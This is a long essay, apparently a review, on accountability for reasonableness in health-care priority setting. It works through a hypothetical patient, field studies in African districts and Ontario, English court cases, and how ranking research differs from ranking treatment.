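No rule says how to weigh these factors against one another, so committee members have to rely on intuition. They can report that severity outweighed cost in one case and not in another, but they can't fully explain why. Habit and outside pressure can therefore influence the decision without anyone noticing.

Badano illustrates the pressure with Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. In 2005, after good initial results in early-stage disease, newspapers attacked the delay in providing it and campaigners took a petition to Downing Street. Local health authorities had to decide whether to pay for the drug before the European regulator had assessed its safety for that use and before NICE had assessed its value. One authority insisted on waiting for a licence, but reversed its decision after the Health Secretary met its staff.

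This case shows how strong the pressure can be, but the pressure was hardly hidden. Badano accepts that publicity helps, since no official would openly admit to funding a drug to please its manufacturer. But he argues that it stops helping once a committee has listed its reasons and has only its intuition to explain how it balanced them. A defender of A4R could reply that a record of many decisions may reveal pressure that a single notice doesn't. If a committee keeps finding that innovation outweighs cost whenever a drug has a loud campaign behind it, someone comparing the notices might spot the pattern. But that takes years, and it doesn't help the patients who lost out in the early cases.

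Badano suggests a "full acceptability condition" as a possible replacement for relevance. Decision-makers would look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. Because somebody always loses, they would choose the option that is most acceptable to the person who likes it least. They would find it by comparing people's claims in pairs, without adding them up. Badano thinks this might also exclude criteria such as innovation, because innovation is not itself any patient's claim.

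It is unclear what this method would recommend for Elena, because comparing people in pairs does not settle whom to compare her with. The exercise programmes would prevent about 40 heart attacks a year among 4,000 people, lowering each member's annual risk by about one percentage point. Elena's claim seems stronger than any one member's claim to that reduction in risk, but weaker than the claim of one of the 40 people who would actually have had a heart attack, because a heart attack can kill. Badano leaves the full development of his proposal for later, including how far it might have to allow claims to be added up when a larger group's claims are weaker but still serious.

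A lottery would remove intuition from the last step. In *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs*, Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025) defend using one to allocate resources for rare-disease drugs. They think the case is strongest when there isn't enough for everyone, the substantive reasons don't decide who should benefit, and fairness demands an impartial choice. Reasons may fail to decide because two options are equally good or because there is too little evidence. Options may also be "on a par", meaning that each is better in some respects, but overall neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, one drug might treat a more severe disease in adults, while another treats a milder disease in children with more certain results. If no relevant reason favours either drug, a committee that simply picks one may be acting on prejudice or a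 conflict of interest.

A committee could use a lottery to choose between drugs, or between patients when a hospital can't afford an approved drug for all of them. Either way, its members first have to agree that the reasons don't settle the choice. People who disagree about Elena's case usually don't believe that, since each side thinks the reasons favour its own conclusion. A lottery therefore works better when a committee is unsure than when it is divided.

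### Unequal power

A committee can invite everyone and still hear from only some of them. Suppose Elena's insurer adds three outsiders to its committee: a senior cardiologist, an economist from the infusion's manufacturer, and a patient with the muscle disease who has never read a clinical trial report. If the patient receives a 300-page file two days before the meeting and says almost nothing, the insurer can still meet all four conditions.

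Gibson, Martin and Singer proposed a further condition in 2005 to deal with such differences in power. According to *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting*, the organizers first identify power differences between participants, then develop and carry out strategies to reduce them. *Challenges to fair decision-making processes in the context of health care services*, a study from Tanzania, calls the condition "empowerment" and explains that prejudice lowers people's sense of their own worth, which makes them less open and less willing to speak. Training and orientation can help them contribute.

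The objection is that status affects which reasons people voice and which ones others take seriously, and that no condition of A4R deals with status. A defender might reply that the relevance condition already forbids deciding on the basis of rank, which would rule out a decision if the chairman wrote that the cardiologist's seniority had settled it. But the published reasons would not show the patient's silence, so nobody could appeal against it. The objection seems to succeed, and Daniels (2018), in *Combining A4R and MCDA in priority setting for health*, grants much of it. He writes that drug companies belong among the stakeholders but must not dominate, and that charisma and showmanship should not bias the findings. He adds that researchers still need to learn how to correct for these influences.

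The extra condition does not specify how small the differences in power must become, and it helps only people who are already taking part. But evaluators have started to use it, for instance in *A qualitative evaluation of priority-setting by the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel* in Kenya.

### Explicit criteria and weights

In his 2018 commentary, Daniels also responds to the criticism that the relevance condition is vague. He endorses combining A4R with multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which scores options against explicit criteria. Critics of MCDA usually say it neglects legitimacy, so he thinks each method could supply what the other lacks.

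*How Intersectoral Priority Setting Can Support Action on Social Determinants of Health*, a case study from Pakistan, lists the steps of MCDA. The users define the problem, choose criteria, measure how each option performs, score the options, weight the criteria and calculate totals. They then deal with uncertainty and examine the results. Elena's committee might produce this table, with invented scores out of 100:

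| Criterion | Weight | Infusion | Exercise programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total health gain | 40% | 20 | 80 |
| Severity of disease | 30% | 90 | 50 |
| Lack of alternatives | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Strength of evidence | 10% | 30 | 80 |
| **Weighted total** | | **58** | **59** |

The exercise programmes win by one point. If the committee moved five percentage points of weight from total health gain to severity, the infusion would win by 61.5 to 57.5. Elena can now see that the decision depended on a small difference in weights, and she can challenge it. This partly answers Badano's worry about hidden pressure, especially if the committee fixes its weights before it knows which drugs it will assess.

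MCDA doesn't determine what the weights should be, and people who disagreed about the decision will probably disagree about the weights too. Adding up the scores is also a moral choice, because it lets a large gain on one criterion make up for any loss on another. A4R provides a way to choose and revise the criteria in public. Daniels suggests that a broad range of stakeholders could select the criteria through democratic deliberation, but he says researchers still have to work out which stakeholders should take part at which level of a health system.

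He is also unsure how anyone could tell whether the combination works. A survey might show that people regard decisions as more legitimate, but he doubts that it could measure fairness in the same way. More people might call a decision fair because they hold racist or misogynist views.

### Duties to the people who lose

Jansen, Baltussen and Bærøe (2018) argue in *Stakeholder Participation for Legitimate Priority Setting* that health authorities owe special accountability to people whom a decision may harm, including people other than the patients who are refused treatment. Elena belongs to this group because she would lose health directly. If the insurer had paid for her infusion, the heart patients would have lost health indirectly. Having to deliver the bad news could harm her neurologist by damaging their relationship. A clinic manager who has to carry out a refusal he strongly opposes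 can object that it compromises his integrity.

Their checklist turns this duty into 29 questions for health authorities. Four help identify the people at risk of harm, and eight concern how to include them, from choosing topics to evaluating decisions. Nine concern whether participation is meaningful, for example whether people have enough time and know how the authority will use their input. Four deal with communication and four with appeals. The underlying test is whether the officials would have felt respected and properly involved if they had been included on the same terms.

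The patient's silence on Elena's committee would show that the committee fails several items on this list. The checklist therefore does more than A4R's four conditions to address unequal power and the position of losers. But it has no pass mark, and Jansen and colleagues say there is no decisive evidence on what the right answers are. They also leave the final decision to an acceptable voting rule or to legitimately appointed decision-makers. An authority could answer every question well and still have to decide how much weight to give severity.

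### Open and Inclusive

The World Bank published *Open and Inclusive* in 2023 with the Norwegian Institute of Public Health and a centre at the University of Bergen. It covers how governments raise, pool and spend money for health. Its three principles are equality, impartiality and consistency over time. Its seven criteria are reason-giving, transparency, accurate and complete information, inclusiveness, participation, revisability and enforcement.

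The philosopher Dan Hausman objects that these criteria have little to do with fairness and much more with legitimacy and the appearance of fairness. He thinks a fair distribution matters most, and process matters only when it helps achieve one or when principles leave the details open. Voorhoeve and colleagues, three of the report's seven authors, answer that people whose health and savings are at stake are owed a justification even when officials already have the right answer.

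They support this with Ukraine's health financing reform of 2017, which replaced a corrupt system with tax-funded care for the whole population. The reformers hurried and barely engaged with people who preferred insurance tied to contributions. One of the government's lead advisers later said that ignoring this disagreement had caused much more resentment. His recollection is some evidence that poor consultation can make a fair policy harder to sustain, but Hausman could accept that, because sustaining a fair policy serves fair distribution. The moral argument is stronger, because Elena would have had a complaint about a secret refusal even if refusing her was right and nobody ever protested.

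Other critics, Dheepa Rajan and Benjamin Rouffy-Ly, doubt that consistency needs its own principle, since applying an unfair procedure consistently has little value. Voorhoeve and colleagues agree that consistency is worth more when a procedure is already fair. But like Rid, they worry that even an open, participatory body could keep switching between reasonable criteria. They add that this would make planning hard.

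Equality raises the question of who should have an equal say. The United States funds HIV treatment abroad through its PEPFAR programme, so American taxpayers provide the money while people in other countries depend on the decisions. Voorhoeve and colleagues think these people are owed reasons and a substantial voice, but are not convinced they are owed equal influence. They compare these people with university students, who should be heard on policies that affect them but need not have as much influence as permanent staff.

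Even within one country, the public need not take part in every decision, according to the report. It distinguishes "directional" decisions, which set values, from "technical" ones, which apply values already chosen and which governments may leave to experts. Refusing Elena's infusion might be technical if the public had already settled how much severity should count. Otherwise, a committee that called the decision technical would be choosing the values itself. Voorhoeve and colleagues recognize that officials may misuse the "technical" label to avoid public participation.

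They also concede to another critic, John Kinuthia, that *Open and Inclusive* does not specify how to decide when deliberation ends in disagreement. One rule they mention is to adopt whatever everyone accepts, put the rest to a majority vote, and publish the reasons of both the majority and the minority. Under that rule Elena would still lose if most of the committee voted against her, but she could read the minority's argument that the insurer should pay and use it in her appeal.

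## What happened when health systems tried to meet the conditions?

Field researchers have mostly used A4R to evaluate existing decision-making. They describe how a hospital or ministry sets its priorities, compare the description with the four conditions and report the gaps. They have done this for hospital budgets, drug lists, waiting lists and a hospital's decisions during the SARS outbreak. Such a study may find that managers don't publish their reasons, but it can't show what would happen if they did. Finding that out requires changing the process and looking for an effect, which is harder and less common.

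### Grading existing processes

In January 2001, researchers sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of all 160 hospitals in Ontario, and 86 hospitals answered. *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* reports how the executives, or people they chose to answer for them, rated their own hospitals from 1 to 5. With a 4 or 5 counted as success, 75% thought their hospital met the condition for relevance, 57% for revision and appeals, 56% for publicity and 40% for enforcement. About 61% called their priority setting fair overall, while 79% said it achieved its goals.

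Nobody checked these ratings against minutes, published reasons or the opinions of staff and patients. Executives who rated their hospital highly on one condition tended to rate it highly on the others, and to call the process fair. The researchers took this as support for using the four conditions to measure fairness, but executives who are proud of their hospital might give it high marks on everything. The low score for enforcement is more believable, because the executives had little reason to understate it.

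Patients and the people who run a health service can disagree about whether it is fair. *Fairness and legitimacy of decisions during delivery of malaria services* (Tuba, Sandoy and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 38 decision-makers in Kapiri Mposhi, a mostly rural district of Zambia, and nine focus groups, eight of them with outpatients. The decision-makers thought malaria care was fair because medicines were free and plentiful, bed nets were subsidized and every clinic had a qualified health worker. The patients thought it was unfair, complaining that nets arrived erratically, medicines were hard to get, some people had to travel or wait much longer than others, and nobody responded to complaints.

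The two groups also disagreed about who should have a say. Decision-makers named only government bodies, donors and non-governmental organizations (NGOs), while patients added themselves, chiefs, indigenous healers and politicians. Clinic staff had helped to recruit the outpatients straight after their visits, which might have made them more polite, but they still complained. If opinion in Ontario was similarly split, the executives' 61% is weak evidence of how fair the hospitals seemed to anyone else.

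Kapiriri and Martin studied a 1,500-bed hospital in Uganda, where staff described failures to meet the conditions. The hospital asked for about $32 million for 2006/07 and received $13.5 million. They found no system for making its managers give reasons or hear appeals, and decisions often failed to reach the wards. Some heads of department also held university posts and skipped management meetings, and some who attended told their staff nothing. The board meant to represent the public had not yet been formally set up. Kapiriri and Martin acknowledge that a fair process may use resources that a poor hospital needs elsewhere, and suggest that some hospitals might begin with one condition and add the others later.

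A process can fail the conditions even when the decision looks sensible. In 2006 Tanzania had to replace its standard malaria drug because the parasite had become resistant to it. The World Health Organization recommended three combinations, and the government chose artemether-lumefantrine. It was the most effective of the three and the only one with both ingredients in a single tablet, and nobody had documented resistance to either ingredient. Mori and Kaale (2012), in *Priority setting for the implementation of artemisinin-based combination therapy policy in Tanzania*, interviewed 15 people credited as contributors in the new treatment guideline and concluded that the decision process failed all four conditions.

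Radio, television and newspapers had announced the choice in Swahili, but the reasons appeared only in the treatment guideline, which went to public clinics and was hard for patients to get. The task force had 25 members, 21 doctors and 4 pharmacists, all from institutions in Dar es Salaam. The officials who ran the process had no written procedure for choosing members and said they "knew" the main stakeholders. One researcher suspected that he would have been left out if he had not contacted the ministry about his findings. There was no way to appeal and no outside check, although some interviewees worried that drug companies were pushing for changes in policy.

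The verdict on relevance is harsher than the evidence supports. Mori and Kaale say that the government's reasons met the condition and that only stakeholder involvement fell short. Researchers who agree on these facts could still grade the process differently, depending on whether they think the condition requires stakeholders to take part. On Daniels's view it doesn't, so the government probably met the condition.

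Rich countries with capable administrations have similar gaps. In 2004, Ontario launched a C$222.5 million strategy to shorten waits for five types of care, including cancer surgery and hip and knee replacements. Bruni, Laupacis and colleagues (2007), in *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, examined 25 documents and interviewed 28 people, mostly leaders of the strategy and others close to it. The government published each expert panel's report online within ten working days and advertised the website. But it did not publish how or why it made its decisions, and there was no formal way to appeal them.

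Canada's federal and provincial governments had jointly chosen the five types of care. Some interviewees thought public demand had driven the choice, but Bruni and colleagues found no documents to support this. One person said the five "came off the top of somebody's head somewhere", and others thought politicians had wanted to please ageing voters. If so, the government could not have published an acceptable rationale, however good its website was.

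### Changing how three districts decide

Researchers in Tanzania first tested whether health planners would want to use A4R. Mshana, Shemilu and colleagues (2007), in *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting*, describe six workshops in 2005, attended by about 116 planners, health workers, officials and community members. The participants, who had not yet tried A4R, were enthusiastic but also had doubts. One community member hadn't known that people like them could be involved in setting the district's priorities. A senior nurse asked how planners could explain why they had left out a community's priority while an influential person was going around making promises.

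The REACT project, funded by the European Union, tried to meet the conditions in three districts, each with between 241,000 and 342,000 inhabitants. It began in 2006 in Mbarali in Tanzania, Malindi in Kenya and Kapiri Mposhi in Zambia. Tuba and colleagues had interviewed patients in Kapiri Mposhi as part of the groundwork. *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* (Byskov, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) reports the main results.

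In each district, three or four senior health managers and one or two researchers formed a team. The team described how managers were making decisions, evaluated this against the four conditions, helped improve it and repeated the cycle. REACT paid for meetings but gave the districts no money for services. Its baseline studies had found that none of the three districts met the conditions. In July and August 2010, near the end of the project, the researchers interviewed 54 people, 24 of whom belonged to the district health teams or managed their programmes.

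The districts applied A4R to very different degrees:

| | Mbarali | Malindi | Kapiri Mposhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers began applying A4R | 2008 | 2009 | 2008 |
| Meetings of the project team | 18 | 3 | monthly |
| Head of district health services | stayed until near the end | changed repeatedly | stayed throughout |
| Reported change | more open planning, few appeals | very limited | widest participation, more appeals |

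In Malindi, violence after Kenya's 2007 election disrupted the start of the work, and the government split the health ministry in two. Each time a senior officer was transferred, the team waited two or three months for a replacement. The hospital's director and one other manager went on applying the conditions in their own work, but the practice did not spread much beyond them.

Kapiri Mposhi showed the most progress. Managers revived health committees that had stopped meeting, and brought nurses and neighbourhood representatives into planning. When workers who sprayed houses against mosquitoes performed badly, the managers blamed unclear hiring rules. They wrote open criteria and asked outsiders to help oversee recruitment, and they reported that the new teams worked better. One manager said that decisions used to be final, but now people who disliked them appealed and the managers sometimes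 changed them.

Zulu, Michelo and colleagues (2014), in *Increased fairness in priority setting processes within the health sector*, compared 49 interviews from before the change in Kapiri Mposhi with 18 from after it. They also found more attention to fairness, but attributed it only partly to REACT. The district had a respected director who was open to advice, and a provincial official told the researchers that REACT had "just supplemented the efforts" of good local leaders.

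The Mbarali case shows why managers' reports should be checked. Health managers there decided to invite women, young people, disadvantaged groups and people living with HIV to planning meetings, and interviewees said this had made decisions more legitimate. But the minutes showed that the community groups had not been invited. The managers explained that they could not add participants without approval from the district's chief official and had no money to pay people for attending. Instead they visited twelve villages to ask about priorities, and community representatives finally joined the planning for 2011/12.

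The same managers translated the district's priorities into Swahili and pinned them up in hospitals, clinics and village offices. *Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania* (Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues, 2011) reproduces part of one such notice, which lists activities, such as running outreach clinics or buying diabetes drugs, with the amount and source of the money for each. Villagers could learn from the notice what the district planned to spend, but not why diabetes drugs had taken priority over something else. Byskov and colleagues found that none of the three districts regularly published its reasons.

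Of the ten facilities that displayed the notices, reportedly only one received any appeals. Managers told Maluka and colleagues that people did not yet know they had a right to comment. Hospital workers said their bosses might recognize their handwriting if they appealed. So a low number of appeals is poor evidence that people are satisfied. Many interviewees also doubted that appeals could work in Mbarali, because the central government earmarked funds and often paid them late, and managers could not move money between activities once the ministry had approved the plan. Some managers were reluctant to announce priorities because citizens would complain if the money never came.

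REACT shows that ordinary district managers can adopt parts of A4R without extra money for services, and that they find it useful. It provides little evidence about A4R's effects, because it had no comparison districts and ended too early to detect changes in health, or in the quality, equity and public trust of services. Most of the people interviewed at the end were managers or officials, who had reason to tell the researchers that the project had gone well. Byskov and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by checking interviews against records. They acknowledge that they cannot attribute changes in services to A4R.

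The comparison between districts is also hard to interpret. A4R took hold best where the head of health services stayed longest and was most committed to it. Perhaps A4R only works under stable leadership, or perhaps a good director in Kapiri Mposhi would have opened up the planning meetings without A4R. Three districts are too few to separate these explanations.

### Appeals and enforcement through the law

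These processes most often lack enforcement. Ontario's executives rated it lowest, and researchers found none at the Ugandan hospital or in Tanzania's choice of drug. In the REACT districts, the health managers took on enforcement by default, so they were supervising themselves. Mbarali had a board with legal authority to approve the health plan, but one member told Maluka and colleagues that the managers had never submitted a plan to it. Formal appeals are nearly as rare. The publicity condition appears to be met more often only because many bodies announce their decisions, though without giving reasons.

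England has had more of these procedures. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* mentions that some scholars regard NICE, the national drug appraisal body, as an example of A4R in practice. NICE publishes the reasoning behind its recommendations. Before NICE issues final guidance on a drug, the manufacturer and the patient and professional groups it has consulted can appeal to a panel that took no part in the appraisal. They can argue that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. If the panel agrees, the appraisal committee usually has to reconsider the issue.

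Courts can review the decisions of NICE and the local health authorities. In a judicial review, a judge asks whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, and can quash its decision. The judge does not normally decide what the body should have bought. The court's role is similar to that of the regulator in Elena's case, except that a court acts only when somebody sues.

A dispute over the breast cancer drug Herceptin shows how this can help a patient. In 2005 the local health authority in Swindon refused to fund it for Ann Marie Rogers, who had early-stage disease. Its policy was to pay only in exceptional cases, but it said that cost had played no part in the policy. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled the policy irrational, because if cost was not a factor, there was no sensible basis for treating one eligible patient and not another. The authority had to reconsider. It might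 have won if it had openly said that it couldn't afford the drug for everyone. The court rejected the policy because the stated rationale did not fit the decision, a fault that the publicity and relevance conditions are also meant to expose.

But judges haven't always required the kind of explanation that A4R does. In 1995 a health authority in Cambridge refused to spend about £75,000 on further treatment for a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia. Its doctors thought the treatment had little chance of success. The first judge said the authority had to explain the priorities that led it to refuse. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision the same day because it thought it unrealistic to expect the authority to show which other patient would go without if it paid for the girl. Elena's insurer gave her that kind of comparison when it described the exercise programmes for heart patients. English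 common law still imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, although legislation or the circumstances often require them.

In another case, the judges required more than the publicity condition clearly does. NICE had restricted the use of donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and had given its manufacturer, Eisai, a read-only copy of the economic model behind the restriction. Eisai could read the calculations but could not easily test how changing an assumption affected the result. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to hand over a fully working version, even though NICE already disclosed a great deal. The judges reasoned that a party NICE had invited to comment should have a proper chance to answer the case against it.

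Under A4R, more people are owed an explanation than a court would hear from. If Elena took her insurer to court, the judge would probably not hear from the 40 people who would have heart attacks if the money went to her, because nobody can identify them in advance. Companies and organized patient groups can also afford lawyers more easily than a single patient can. A court asks only whether a reasonable authority could have reached the decision, which is a looser test than whether fair-minded people could accept the reasons as relevant. The law can therefore make a body follow its procedures and answer those who sue, but it does not check whether the body has justified its decision to everyone who lost out.

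### Do the people who lose accept the decision?

Losers can have good reason to accept a decision without accepting it, and none of the studies above shows whether they do accept decisions that meet the conditions. Kapiriri and Martin didn't interview patients, and neither did Mori and Kaale. Tuba and colleagues listened to patients, but in a district that was not yet meeting the conditions. REACT interviewed few people outside the health system and did not follow people who had lost an appeal.

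The 2015 protocol *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* proposed to test whether institutions that do well on the four conditions are also judged well by the people affected. Kieslich and Littlejohns wrote that they knew of no study showing this either way. They planned to study England's clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that bought health care for their areas from 2013 until they were replaced in 2022.

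The researchers planned first to score a random sample of groups with an audit tool, using public documents such as minutes and mission statements. The tool covers four process values (institutional setting, transparency, accountability and participation) and four content values (clinical effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, fairness and solidarity). For each value, the user rates from 1 to 5 how sure they are that the group can demonstrate it. The researchers would then interview patients' groups, clinicians and members of the public to see whether the highest-scoring groups were also the ones whose decisions people regarded as legitimate.

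The tool would be an imperfect test of A4R. None of its eight values is about appeals, so a group could score well while offering patients no way to challenge a refusal. The tool also includes cost-effectiveness and solidarity, which A4R does not require a decision-maker to favour. If high-scoring groups were more popular, it would be hard to tell whether people liked the process or those two values.

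Trust may also lead to openness rather than result from it, since a group that people already trust may find it easier to publish its reasons when it expects a friendlier response. Kieslich and Littlejohns also anticipated that people might still distrust a group that meets every condition, because of party politics or old local alliances. They planned to ask about particular decisions as well as general opinions, which would help, but a patient organization's view of its commissioners can't substitute for the view of someone whose treatment they refused.

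The protocol contains no findings. A more direct test would compare people refused similar treatments, some by a body that gave reasons and heard appeals and others by a body that did neither, and ask whether they thought the body was entitled to refuse them. It would have to include people who never appealed, because people can keep quiet for reasons other than agreement, as the hospital workers in Mbarali did.

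## What changes when research is ranked instead of treatment?

Elena can appeal because the infusion exists, she knows she needs it, and she knows who refused to pay for it. Suppose instead that nobody ever developed it. Ten years ago, when Elena was 24 and had no symptoms, a laboratory wanted $3 million to study the protein the infusion would have targeted. An academic society had just asked 60 experts to rank 40 topics in muscle research, and they ranked this protein 31st. A government agency, two charities and a drug company all saw the ranking, and none funded the laboratory. Today Elena has a disease with no treatment, and she has never heard of the ranking or the laboratory.

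The basic argument for applying A4R to research is that research funders face the same kind of scarcity as insurers, and people disagree about which patients should benefit first. Bridget Pratt and three colleagues suggested in *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting* (2018) that A4R's requirements "might be adapted" for research by future work that takes the existing criticisms into account. Others have assumed that A4R applies. Millum, Sandman and Pinxten reviewed 89 documents in *Ethics and health research priority setting* (2024) and found several that rely on A4R, but little critical discussion of how research differs from care.

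### Advice and funding decisions

Millum and colleagues count both rankings and funding decisions as priority setting, whether the scarce resource is money, researchers' time, an MRI machine or patients who could join a trial.

They call priority setting explicit when the people doing it think of it in those terms. It is implicit when a funder claims only to fund the best science, because its choices still affect who benefits. Priority setting is direct when the decision-maker hands out the resource itself, and indirect when it tries to influence others who do, as a patients' group does when it campaigns for more research. The two distinctions can combine in four ways, as these invented examples show:

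| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | A charity reserves $3 million for a topic that it has named a priority | The academic society publishes its ranking of 40 topics |
| **Implicit** | An agency funds the applications that its reviewers consider the best science | A university trains more cancer researchers than muscle researchers because more students apply |

The academic society binds nobody, so it needs less authority than an insurer does. How much it has to justify depends on how far funders follow its advice. But it should still publish its reasons, because funders can't judge advice without them. The agency could not tell from the number 31 alone whether the experts thought the disease too rare or the science too difficult, or whether hardly any of them had worked on the protein.

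The agency's refusal is a separate act and needs its own justification. The agency can adopt the society's reasons if it has read them and agrees with them, but telling patients that "the experts ranked it 31st" doesn't explain why their disease came behind others. Funders may not even use rankings. Millum and colleagues cite interviews with 22 British research funders, none of which made a proposal's fit with a research priority a major or explicit part of its decisions. Unless someone applies the four conditions to each act separately, the society can tell critics that it only gave advice, and the agency can tell them that it only followed the experts.

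Implicit priority setting causes a different problem for the publicity condition. The agency could truthfully report that the laboratory's application scored 6.1 and that the cut-off was 6.5. It would have published its decision and its reason, but nobody would learn that it had favoured some groups of patients over others. The agency would have to recognize that choice before it could explain it.

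### Who can appeal?

If the agency hears appeals, the laboratory is the obvious party to bring one. But its researchers want a grant, whereas future patients want a treatment. If the agency had given the $3 million to a rival laboratory with a better plan for studying the same protein, the researchers would have had a grievance, but Elena would not. An appeals procedure that only applicants can use therefore protects researchers more than patients.

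Elena can object to how the protein study was ranked even though, at 24, she had no right to it. Pierson and Millum (2018), in *Health Research Priority Setting*, argue that individuals typically have no right to benefits that only research can produce. Projects often fail or lead to findings that nobody puts into practice, so the expected benefit to any particular person is low. But A4R never gave Elena a right to the infusion either. It gave her a claim to a decision based on relevant reasons, and that claim doesn't depend on whether anyone could have named her at the time. Her insurer counted the 40 people whose heart attacks it hoped to prevent, even though it couldn't name them.

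Research differs from treatment partly in degree. A treatment decision usually involves at least one identifiable person who can object, while a research decision may have no such person on either side.

An individual exception makes no sense for a study that never took place, so it makes more sense to revise the policy. The society could repeat its survey every three years and accept objections from anyone in between. But mistakes are harder to discover in research than in treatment. When one insurer refuses a drug, patients elsewhere may still take it, and their results can show that the refusal was wrong. If every funder turns down the protein study, nobody produces the evidence that would have shown that it was worth funding.

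Someone else could speak for the people who can't appeal. Pratt, van der Graaf and Samuel (2026), in *WHO's criteria for ethical health research priority-setting*, recommend that panels judging grants for research on climate change and health include future generations, for example through "thought models" or procedural arrangements. A panel could give one member the job of arguing for people not yet born.

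That member would still have to know how much those people should count. Studies of how to protect people from heatwaves mostly help those alive now or soon, while studies of how to reduce emissions also help people in the distant future. Emissions studies will therefore tend to win if everyone counts equally, because they have far more beneficiaries, but heatwave studies will tend to win if people in the distant future hardly count. Pratt and her co-authors want these future people to have substantial but perhaps not equal weight. A panel would have to decide what "substantial" means, so it would face the same disagreement about aggregation that Daniels found in health care, with many more people on one side.

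### Deep inclusion

An appeal comes too late for most of the people whom a research ranking affects, so it matters more who helps to make the ranking. Pratt and her colleagues have developed a demanding standard for this, which they call "deep inclusion". According to Millum and colleagues, it has three dimensions:

- Breadth is the range of groups that take part and the number of people from each.
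- Qualitative equality means that participants are equally able to influence the result, so that powerful people do not have more say.
- The quality of non-elite participation runs from consultation, in which people outside the elite give information or feedback, to a full partnership in which they share decisions throughout.

The academic society could invite three patients to join its 60 experts and still do badly on all three dimensions. The patients would be heavily outnumbered, and they might all be well-educated people from one city. They might stay quiet when a famous professor disagrees with them. If they arrive after the experts have drawn up the list of 40 topics, they can't add a question that matters to them, such as one about breathing support at home. Pratt describes the usual outcome as "presence without voice and voice without influence". Pratt (2020), in *Developing a toolkit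 for engagement practice*, warns that engaging communities without attention to power and diversity can be tokenistic.

Deep inclusion requires more than A4R. On Daniels's account, a committee of experts could meet the four conditions without including patients, and the further condition on differences of power covers only part of qualitative equality. Whether research needs the higher standard depends on why people should take part. One reason is their knowledge. Patients know which symptoms are hardest to live with, and scientists know which questions they might be able to answer. Interviews could supply much of that knowledge without giving patients a vote. Another reason is that people who are affected, or who are citizens of the country funding the research, have a right to a say. That reason supports sharing decisions with them as well as collecting their opinions.

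Deep inclusion can't bring in people who will become ill later. The society could have invited a 50-year-old who already had the muscle disease, and he would have understood much of what Elena would face. But he might reasonably have preferred research on better wheelchairs to a protein study he wouldn't live to see finished.

Broad participation can also produce an unjust ranking. Millum and Pierson (2019), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries on "Health Research Priority Setting"*, give the example of participants who rank mental health low because they think mental illness is not real or is the sufferer's own fault. They favour inclusive processes when these lead to better decisions, but are less sure whether funders should use them for any other reason. Under Rid's repair of A4R, principles of justice could exclude such a ranking before anyone asked whether the process was fair. The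 repair would not help with less obvious prejudices, which can look like ordinary disagreement about priorities.

### Reasons about results that nobody has yet

Elena's insurer knew that the infusion gave patients about seven more months of walking, but the society's experts had no such figure. Pierson and Millum point out that a research funder may not know whether a project will lead to any treatment, how well the treatment would work or who would get it. Officials once underestimated the cost of developing an HIV vaccine by tens of billions of dollars.

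Some critics think research is too unpredictable to be judged by its benefits. In *Practical Problems Related to Health Research Funding Decisions*, Resnik (2018) objects to Pierson and Millum's framework partly because large sums sometimes achieve little while chance discoveries lead to breakthroughs. For example, sequencing a mouse leukaemia virus later helped scientists classify HIV, and research on sex in bacteria led to modern genetics. In their reply, Millum and Pierson accept that precise estimates are impossible but defend rough comparisons. Cancer research is more likely to help people with cancer than people with Alzheimer's disease, and a study of clinics in Rwanda is more likely to help Rwandans than Peruvians.

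That seems right about who will benefit, but a ranking also depends on how likely the benefit is. Suppose the society ranks projects by expected benefit, which is the chance of success multiplied by the health the project would produce. A trial of two existing physiotherapy programmes has a 60% chance of producing 1,000 QALYs, so its expected benefit is 600 QALYs. The protein study has a 2% chance of leading to a treatment worth 40,000 QALYs, so its expected benefit is 800 QALYs and it ranks higher. If the chance is 1%, the figure falls to 400 and the study ranks lower. Nobody can show which chance is right, even afterwards, because one failed project is consistent with both.

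This makes the relevance condition harder to apply. People who disagreed about treating the 10 or the 1,000 at least agreed on the numbers. In research, a moral preference can influence the numbers without anyone noticing. An expert who thinks rare diseases are neglected might estimate 2%, while a colleague who disagrees might estimate 1%. Both can give the same relevant reason, the expected benefit to patients. The society could reduce the problem by publishing each expert's estimate and showing how the ranking changes when it uses the highest or the lowest.

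It also has to decide whether a low chance of success should count against a project in its own right. Participants in the workshop behind *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting* proposed likelihood of success as a criterion, but noticed that it could disadvantage basic science. The protein study is basic science, and its main benefit might have been to a later project that nobody had thought of yet.

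People also disagree about whether research funding should match the harm each disease does. Critics of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of health research, complain that HIV/AIDS's share of its budget is much larger than its share of the country's disease burden, and that migraine's is much smaller. Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, finds a version of their view defensible if it gives extra weight to severe disease and if scientific opportunities are equal. Someone who cares most about total benefit could answer that money should go wherever the next dollar achieves most, even if that leaves little for a common disease. Both reasons are relevant, so the relevance condition doesn't settle this choice either.

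### Enforcement without a single regulator

Elena's insurer answers to one regulator, but in research, governments, international bodies, charities, companies and universities all set priorities. Millum and colleagues find no agreed global agenda and no division of labour among funders. The four funders who turned down the protein study might each have decided carefully. The agency may have expected the charities to pay for it, while the charities may have thought it too basic for them and expected the agency to pay. A regulator that checked each decision would find nothing wrong, and the study would still have no money. A4R tests the conduct of a decision-maker, and no decision-maker here chose to leave the topic unfunded.

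Foreign funding makes enforcement even harder. Pratt and her colleagues mention a faculty at a South African research institution that in one year received $232,000 from within the country and $10,786,000 from the NIH. Even an excellent South African process for setting national research priorities, with appeals and an independent inspector, would have no authority over the NIH, which supplied most of this faculty's money.

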